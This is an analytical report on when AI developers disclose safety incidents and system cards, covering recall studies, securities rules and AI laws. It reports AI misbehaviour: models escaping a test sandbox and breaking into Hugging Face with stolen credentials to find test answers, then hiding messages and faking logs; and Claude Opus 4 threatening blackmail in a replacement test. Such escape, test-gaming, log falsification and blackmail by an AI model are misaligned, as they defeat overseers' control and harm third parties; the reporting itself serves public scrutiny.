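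A company can also release good news on the day it discloses a breach. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* found that the small fall in share price after a disclosure was offset when the company released more positive news than usual that day. Each additional positive report could raise the return by 0.47%. If the breach alone would lower the share price by 1%, two extra reports would nearly cancel the fall.

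This is closer to disclosing an incident on launch day than anything in the Friday studies. But it doesn't show that the companies released the good news because of the breach. A company with a new product to announce would have issued more positive reports that day anyway, and its shares might have risen for that reason. The study also found that disclosure laws reduced returns even when companies released good news to limit the fall in their share price.

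### Product recalls in clusters

Car recalls also resemble AI incident disclosures in that several competitors sell similar products, and a fault in one makes people wonder about the others. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied whether carmakers consider their rivals' recalls when timing their own. They distinguished a leading recall, which starts a cluster, from the following recalls it prompts.

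A study of 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013 found that 73% belonged to clusters, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Study*. The average cluster lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls. If the recalls had been spread evenly over those 48 years, there would still have been about six every 34 days. The case for clustering therefore depends on evidence that the leading recall makes others more likely, not on the size of the clusters.

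The first carmaker to announce a recall suffered a fall in its share price 67% larger than those of companies that announced recalls shortly afterwards, so if a follower's shares lost 3%, the leader's would lose 5%. A carmaker that knows of a defect can therefore limit the fall considerably by waiting, provided another company goes first, but if every company waits, defective cars stay on the road.

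Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the pattern as hiding in the herd, in which a company announces its recall when other recalls are already attracting attention. Hood would count this as a presentational strategy, whereas what Hood calls herding is a policy strategy. Hiding in the herd may work less well for some kinds of news, since similar stories seemed to increase coverage in Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disasters. A run of AI incidents could draw more attention to the whole subject while giving each company a smaller share of the blame.

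A smaller penalty for followers doesn't prove that they timed their recalls to hide them. Leading recalls may involve worse defects, or other carmakers' share prices may already have fallen when the first recall was announced, leaving a smaller drop for later. Carmakers also have honest reasons to announce recalls together. If several buy the same faulty part, they may all learn of the defect in the same week. A responsible company that hears of a rival's faulty brakes will also inspect its own, and may find a defect.

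AI developers could produce a cluster in any of these ways, and the explanations differ mainly in what the followers knew beforehand.

| Why other developers follow | When they learned of their own incident | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Silence has become expensive, as in the model of Acharya and colleagues | Before the first disclosure | Incidents milder than people had assumed |
| They want to hide in the herd | Before the first disclosure | Incidents of any severity, including worse ones |
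| The first disclosure made them search their own records | After the first disclosure | Whatever the search turned up |
| They share a cause, such as the same faulty software | At about the same time as the first developer | Incidents much like the first one |

If a developer says it searched its records because of a rival's disclosure, dated entries showing when the search began would support that explanation. If staff had already written a report on the incident two months earlier, the explanation would fail, and the developer would have to say why it had not disclosed the incident then.

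Outsiders usually can't tell how long a carmaker waited to issue a recall, because they don't know when it discovered the defect. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, told Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business that the US road safety regulator doesn't require carmakers to report when they first became aware of a defect. The Food and Drug Administration does require this date for the products it oversees, so it can measure how long a company took to issue a recall. Wowak argued that the same rule for carmakers might discourage them from waiting for others to announce recalls first. The equivalent for an AI incident would be to publish the date anyone at the developer first noticed it and the date the developer decided to tell the public.

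## What the law requires companies to disclose, to whom and how fast

AI developers have some legal duties to disclose failures, but most are new, cover only extreme events and require no more than a confidential report. Politicians have almost none of these duties, though they have others that developers mostly lack.

### Listed companies and the right to stay silent

US securities law imposes no general duty to publish bad news. A company can lawfully stay silent about something that would halve its share price until a particular rule requires disclosure. Such rules cover annual and quarterly reports, certain sudden events, and the documents for selling shares to the public. Politicians face no real equivalent of these rules. If a finance minister holds back bad borrowing figures until after an election, bondholders who lose money as a result ordinarily can't sue the minister.

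Most of the rules apply only to material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. When an outcome is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its size, as the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that an incident will cost it $2 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. For a developer worth $10 billion, that is 2% of its value, and investors would probably want to know. For a company worth $3 trillion, it is less than 0.01%, and its lawyers could reasonably call the incident immaterial. Courts also consider non-financial factors, such as whether an incident casts doubt on managers' honesty. Still, company size may partly explain why Allmendinger and colleagues found fewer than 2% of AI incidents in the filings of the companies involved.

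In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court further reduced the legal risk of staying silent. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil, and its reports didn't discuss an international shipping rule that was about to reduce demand for that oil. When the company announced in February 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%, and investors sued. The Court held unanimously that private investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), to sue over a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject. They can use it to sue over a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out critical information. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

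A listed AI developer that never mentions a break-in by its agent has committed a pure omission. If the break-in happened during testing and the developer announces on launch day that its agents behaved well in testing, it has probably told a half-truth. Silence is therefore legally riskier around a launch, when a developer publishes many claims about safety. The developer can reduce the risk by making vaguer claims or by disclosing the incident before the launch, which is the opposite of what the launch-window hypothesis predicts.

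After the ruling, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can still penalise a company for leaving required facts out of its reports. People who buy shares in a public offering can also still sue if the registration statement, the main document for the offering, omits a material fact it should have contained.

Listed companies also have to report certain events on a public form, the 8-K, usually within four business days. Since December 2023 these events have included material cybersecurity incidents. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can allow a postponement for national security or public safety. The rule concerns the company's own computer systems, so if an AI agent escaped from a listed developer's test network and damaged someone else's server,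 the escape might count as an incident, but the damage to that server would not clearly count.

Alphabet (the owner of Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed in the United States and have all these duties. Alibaba, a Chinese developer with shares in New York, files a form for foreign companies that has no four-day deadline for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic became large companies through private investment. In late 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and the *Financial Times* reported the same of Anthropic.

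The duties apply in stages, so anyone studying a disclosure has to check which stage the company had reached at the time. The anti-fraud rule applies even to a private company when it sells shares to investors. A company that files for a public offering has to describe its material risks in the registration statement. It also has to limit promotional statements while the offering is pending, although it can keep publishing routine factual information. Lawyers could delay a safety disclosure in that period out of legal caution rather than to avoid blame, but a company could also use their caution as an excuse. The 8-K deadlines apply only after the company has registered its shares.

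### What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

AI laws apply to private and listed developers alike. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Four kinds of event qualify. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to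 get around controls or monitoring. This requires no injury, but it must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. If delaying disclosure were worth close to the $262 million that Foerderer and Schuetz's estimates imply for data breaches, the fine alone would not deter an AI developer.

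A lawsuit could cost much more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most companies do less. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, even though that was common at the time. If attackers used a flaw against more firms while the developer kept quiet about it, those firms could similarly argue that a reasonable developer would have warned them. They would still have to prove that the silence caused their losses.

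New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought its definitions close to those in California's law (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

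Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Before the governor signed the bill, Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that it set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The blog anintent points out that this is shorter than the four business days the SEC allows for cybersecurity incidents.

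The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for developers who sign it: a first report within two to 15 days, an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The legal duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and not these duties.

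| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed and start of the clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public | SEC enforcement, with no single maximum |
| California, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
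| California, launches | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York, incidents (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
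| New York, launches (from January 1, 2027) | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, incidents (law takes effect January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code, security | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness | AI Office and national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
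| EU code, harm | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days from awareness | AI Office and national authorities | As above |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose engineers notice odd log entries on day 0 and confirm a serious incident on day 20, and the company's lawyers classify it on day 30. A critic could argue that California's 15 days ended on day 15, while the developer could argue that it "discovered" a critical safety incident only when the lawyers classified it, which would give it until day 45. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* leaves less room for that argument because its reporting period also starts when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. That would be day 20 at the latest, so the report would be due by day 23 even if the lawyers were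 still deliberating. The SEC's rule gives the company the most control over timing, since the reporting period starts with the company's own decision.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers but confined them to an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the environment's one connection to the outside, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI had linked it to its own models. OpenAI published its statement on July 21, according to a California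 State Assembly hearing paper.

Suppose, for the calculation, that OpenAI learned of its responsibility on Monday, July 20.

| Rule | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 23 | No, because neither law was in force |
| SEC, four business days | July 24 | Only to a company with registered shares that judged the incident material the same day |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 | Probably, if a break-in by the model counts as such a breach |
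| California, 15 days | August 4 | No, according to the state |
| EU code, serious harm to property | August 4 | Only if the damage at Hugging Face was serious |

OpenAI published before all of these dates, and only one of the rules required publication, so the law explains little about when it published. Hugging Face's announcement explains more, because a developer has little to gain by waiting once the victim of an attack is publicly looking for the attacker.

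At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that this was because the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Those reasons leave out parts of the statute. A model's deception of its developer can qualify even if it causes no injury, and the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deception to get around monitoring. Snow may still have been right, because the deception must also show a materially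 increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which is hard to establish from the theft of test answers. But the new evidence makes Snow's conclusion less certain than it seemed at the hearing.

It is also uncertain when the time limit for disclosure began to run. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. But a company can detect irregular activity without discovering an incident, and the models reached Hugging Face only later. The outside investigators could have helped establish what the company knew and when, but they agreed not to examine this.

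Hugging Face may have had its own duty to disclose. California requires companies to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information a hacker has taken, and since January 2026 they have generally had 30 days to do so. When KQED published its report, nobody had established whether the models took customer data. The duty falls on the company that suffers the breach rather than the developer whose model causes it, so an AI developer can lose control of when an incident becomes public because another company has to notify its customers.

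### Obeying the law without telling the public

Under these laws, nearly all incident reports go to officials rather than the public, and California and New York both exempt them from their public records laws. A developer can therefore file on time and still choose when, or whether, to publish.

California's legislators exempted these reports from public disclosure because they may contain details that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That risk justifies secrecy until engineers fix the flaw, but much less afterward, and the exemption has no end date.

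After filing a confidential report, a developer can also reassure customers by saying so. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to KQED. The statement was useful and might have comforted customers who had no other source, but they could not tell from it whether the company had acted promptly.

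Filing a report can still make an incident public sooner, because more people could then reveal it. In the earlier example, each outsider had a 5% chance of revealing an incident, and publishing became the better choice once eight outsiders knew. If five outsiders know, the risk of exposure is 23%, but adding three officials who are just as likely to leak would bring the number to eight. Officials with a duty of confidentiality are probably less likely to leak, although California's emergency office and attorney general may pass reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies.

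SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but it doesn't mention journalists. An employee who uses these channels can alert the government, but the developer still decides when to tell the public.

Investigators can eventually obtain the drafts and messages that would show why a company chose a date. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had also asked for key records, with little success.

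Developers may not have to report incidents such as the agents' posts on the German wiki. The Next Web found that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories because it caused no serious security breach or measurable serious harm. When no report is required, developers decide whether and when to disclose an incident.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California lawmakers to strengthen SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Critics could call the request blame avoidance, because it shifted attention from OpenAI's own failure to weak rules for the whole industry. But the amendments would also place new obligations on OpenAI, and the company might sincerely want them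 after learning how badly a test could go.

In November 2026, California still had to ensure that it received enough information on serious incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice. Doing so would improve what officials know. New York may go further, since its new office can require developers to publish information after a critical safety incident. If the office uses this power and sets a deadline, developers will no longer be free to choose when to tell the public about the worst incidents.

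### Duties that politicians have

The British and US Freedom of Information Acts let anyone request government records, but neither gives the public a right to a private AI developer's emails. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer a request. US federal agencies have the same deadline but often take much longer. Both laws allow exceptions, including for some internal advice.

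After Jo Moore's email about burying news, the minister refused to give Theresa May the department's correspondence. Britain's Freedom of Information Act came fully into force only in 2005. After that, a journalist who was refused the same request could have appealed to an independent commissioner. To get such records from AI developers, outsiders have to rely on an investigation or a lawsuit, and curiosity alone is not sufficient grounds for either.

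Freedom of information laws work better against permanent withholding than against short delays. A 20-day deadline for answering requests does little to stop a minister from keeping a damaging report quiet for three weeks, even if somebody already knows what to ask for.

Parliamentary questions come closer to setting the date of disclosure. The British prime minister answers them every Wednesday when the House of Commons is sitting. Ministers are expected to correct mistakes at the earliest opportunity and to resign if they knowingly mislead members. They often don't give a straight answer, but the opposition can ask again the following week and voters can see them avoiding the question. An AI company's chief executive faces no weekly questioning by rivals, though a legislative committee may invite them to a hearing or, with the right powers, compel them to attend.

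SB 53's closest equivalent is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like the securities rule on half-truths, the ban covers what a developer chooses to say and gives nobody the right to demand a statement.

Announcing release dates in advance is the best protection against choosing a convenient day to publish bad statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics fixes the date and hour of its monthly jobs report long in advance, and Britain's official statisticians also announce their release dates beforehand. This prevents news dumping, because a president who expects bad figures can't have them released when the public is distracted, such as during the World Cup final. The president can still divert attention by scheduling a big speech for the same morning.

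An AI developer could copy this by publishing its incidents on, say, the first Tuesday of every month. If it kept to the schedule, bad news would follow a launch only by coincidence or because the developer had moved the launch. OpenAI's voluntary deadlines limit its control over timing less, because they start when a case is ready for disclosure or needs only a minor investigation, and OpenAI judges when that is.

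An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for models used only inside the company, giving the public safety information that didn't depend on launches. Legislators removed this requirement, and now only the state receives safety information on a regular schedule. Large developers send summaries to its Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

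### Reports due on launch day

The public gets safety information mainly at launches, in the transparency reports that California already requires and New York will require from January. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may publish before launch, but most will probably wait until launch day because the assessments can change until the last week and the law doesn't reward publishing early.

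The law therefore ties these reports to the launch but leaves much of their content to the developer. The required items don't include past incidents, so a developer that describes one in its system card has usually chosen to do so. It can also leave the incident out and disclose it separately two weeks later without breaking this rule.

The definition of deployment gives a developer some control over when the report is due. Letting customers use a model counts as deployment, even if only a few get access. Using the model inside the company doesn't count, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a model for its own research for six months and not have to publish a report until it lets customers use it, even if the model misbehaved several times in those months.

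Safety information about older models can also be delayed until a launch. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception saves staff from revising a report that will soon matter less, and a serious incident can still trigger a separate update. But it also means that readers may first learn of some findings about a model already in use when its successor is released, for reasons unrelated to avoiding blame.

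Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators could later compare it with the published version to see whether a redaction protected the public or only the company's reputation.

Launch reports are much easier for the public to check than incident reports. Anyone can see whether a developer published a system card with its model, but only the developer and the state know whether an incident was reported on time. This may be why the first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a launch.

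### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking a commitment in one could violate the law.

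OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's safety advisers agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

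The dispute depends partly on whether the text allowed OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, had read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch. This is a strong point, because a company that waits to explain a safety rule until the day it needs that explanation will look as if it has fitted the rule to the product.

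Timing could also matter legally, because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. If OpenAI only explained what the framework had always meant, it had no change to publish. If it altered the meaning, it was allowed to publish the new text after the launch, but it still had to comply with whichever version was in force on launch day.

Ambiguous wording would help OpenAI more against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, although a court might still prefer the developer's reading of an unclear sentence.

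Even under OpenAI's reading, it is unclear how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept, but a high benchmark rank doesn't prove that a model had reached the level of autonomy OpenAI meant in its framework.

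OpenAI put the explanation in a launch document, but critics found it within about a week and used it against the company. A specialist watchdog reads system cards as closely as analysts read Friday earnings reports, so publishing on launch day offers little protection from its scrutiny.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders may not learn for a long time whether the state took up the complaint. The next dispute could also involve a different document, because OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one California's law covers and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. If a safeguard appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that skipping it breaks no law.

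## Safety reports published together with model launches

The launch-window hypothesis leaves out system cards, even though most of what outsiders learn about a new model's dangers comes from them. Publishing a system card at launch can also affect how many people notice the bad news in it.

### How developers make a system card, and why it comes out at launch

Before a launch, the developer tests the model, asks outsiders to test it, decides how dangerous it is under the company's own rules and writes up the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including harmful requests, health advice and factual errors. Almost 30 pages are about monitorability, or how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. The card also covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for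 deception. When a developer's card includes outsiders' results, the launch date may also determine when the public learns of them.

The custom of publishing safety reports with model launches comes from a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release a short document with each model to help people judge what it was suitable for. People need this document before they choose a model, but developers can't finish it much before launch because they may still be changing the model, and results for an older version could mislead.

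Political promises reinforced the custom of publishing safety reports at launch. At the White House in July 2023, leading developers pledged to publish safety reports for all major public releases, and they made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The 2023 pledge set no deadline, so a developer that published a month after launch could claim to have kept it. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish these reports by the time of deployment.

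*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that of 1,493 evaluation results that developers reported about their own models, 1,302 (87%) came out with the model and 191 came out later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but people may already have adopted a model by the time they appear. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, became available a year and a half after its release.

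The subjects that developers study also make safety findings more likely to be ready at launch. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six universities. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before deployment, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, had declined. A company that does most of its safety research before launch will have most of its findings ready by launch day, whether or not it wants the launch to draw attention away from them. No document comparable to the launch-day safety report covers problems that emerge only after months of use.

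### Favourable news and attentive readers

A safety report published at launch presents unwelcome findings alongside good news about the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), which drew on launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance, opened with that claim and the model's skill at operating ordinary software. Its opening paragraphs did not mention the model's risks.

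But the people best able to understand a model card are also looking for it on launch day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), described the readers who need this information as a small minority trying to track the technology on society's behalf. Some of them also compare cards over time. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns several developers' cards into trading cards so people can find gaps in the reporting.

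Specialists, however, need four hours to read a 120-page card at two minutes a page, and longer to check its claims. The first news stories will be out by then. As with executive orders, the more critical stories may come a day later, when fewer people are following the launch.

A developer could reduce this problem by sending reporters the card as early as it sends the benchmark results. If reporters got only the results in advance, the first stories would be favourable whatever the card contained. Reporters would know whether this had happened, even though the card's date wouldn't show it.

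### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as its most capable model yet. On April 2 a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was "forthcoming". The card still hadn't appeared a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article. It came out weeks after the launch, and Goldman reported that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

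The time needed to investigate is a weak explanation for the delay, since by Google's account the company had already done the tests and mainly had to write them up. Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. That could justify a provisional model card but is a poor reason for publishing none, because paying subscribers could already use the model.

The delay partly fits blame avoidance, because people who chose the model in its first weeks couldn't consider the findings. But silence was a poor way to avoid blame, because in Dye's model it protects a firm only while outsiders think the firm may have nothing to report, and Google had said that it had test results. The missing card drew press coverage, and the critics quoted by Nolan and Kahn blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that pressure to be first had grown, and Kevin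 Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote that companies were releasing models too quickly. If they were right, Google put the launch ahead of publishing the card, which is a different failing from hiding bad results.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic published a 120-page system card when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and most of the coverage focused on one test. The testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that engineers were about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They prompted it to consider the long-term consequences for itself, and designed the scenario to leave it a choice between accepting its replacement and manipulating somebody. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair.

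Headlines said the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". People on social media attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model reported users to the authorities for unethical conduct. Some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company.

The coverage of Anthropic's blackmail test is good evidence that a launch doesn't keep a vivid finding from getting attention. The test had characters and a plot, so reporters could explain it in a sentence, and the launch gave them a reason to write about Anthropic that day. A two-point rise in an error rate, reported on page 80 of the same system card, would have been much more likely to go unnoticed. If developers do use launches to draw attention away from findings, researchers should look for examples among findings that are serious but dull.

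The backlash could also have discouraged other companies from being open. Goldman worried about this, but the late cards mentioned in the same article came out before the backlash, so it can't have delayed them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity risk rating in stages. On August 7, 2026, 27 days before the launch, it said that the model might reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) reported this the same day. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched the model and published the system card on September 3.

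A "Critical" rating meant Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In testing, it found two such flaws and combined them. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI was free to wait but published before the launch, which is the opposite of what the launch-window hypothesis predicts. But it had practical reasons to publish early, since it had to explain why the release was taking longer, and it warned customers that the new safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Early disclosure could also make the rating old news by launch day. On September 1, two days before the launch, OpenAI declined to give a release date, so reporters couldn't tell how close together the disclosure and the launch would be.

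Launch-day coverage reported the risks. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, put the model's cybersecurity rating in the opening summary, beside Brockman's remarks on AGI, and also reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), written for software specialists, described the decline in monitorability as substantial. Most customers also had a few days to read such reports before they could use the model, because OpenAI released it to selected organisations first.

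OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". As evidence, it cited a new test based on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July. In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI thus used its own failure to promote its new model. The improvement may be real and is relevant to customers, but Sol ran without the safeguards used in the public product, and the launch page doesn't make clear whether Astra did too.

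### Cards from 2025 to December 2026

| Release | Safety document | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research, early 2025 | System card | Weeks after the launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card | Weeks after the launch |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it wasn't a "frontier" model and needed no card |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 120-page system card | At launch |
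| Grok 4, July 2025 | Model card | The following month |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | System card | On launch day |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October 2026 update | Separate safety document | October 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Addendum to the Astra card | October 26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | System card with a change log | November 17 |

The clearest cases of late or missing cards come from 2025, before California's law took effect. In two of them, the developer justified having no card at launch by calling the model "experimental" or saying it was not "frontier". OpenAI's treatment of the wiki episode as research had a similar effect.

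OpenAI's record in the autumn of 2026 is much more regular. For smaller releases it published two shorter documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An addendum saves staff from repeating descriptions that still apply, but readers must consult two documents. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is particularly useful for studying timing. Without one, a developer could add an unwelcome finding to a card three weeks after a launch, and later readers would think it had been there at launch.

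By 2026 a different gap had become more important, between published safety results and the models in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers published numerical safety results and six compared successive versions, but none offered a public way to match those results to the exact model a customer was using. Google, for example, lets customers use a general name that always points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. If a provider's change to the model behind such a name makes it less safe, there may be no launch or model card, and no date when anyone expects the provider to disclose the change.

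Models that never go on sale raise a similar problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 after it failed the company's safety tests, and an unlaunched model needs no launch-day card, even if its failures are worse than those of models on sale. Anthropic has partly filled this gap with a risk report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered in August. Such reports are better evidence of openness than launch-day cards, because the developer has no legal launch deadline to meet and no new product to draw attention away from the findings.

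### The pace of launches

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the Xinhua news agency reported in 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026).

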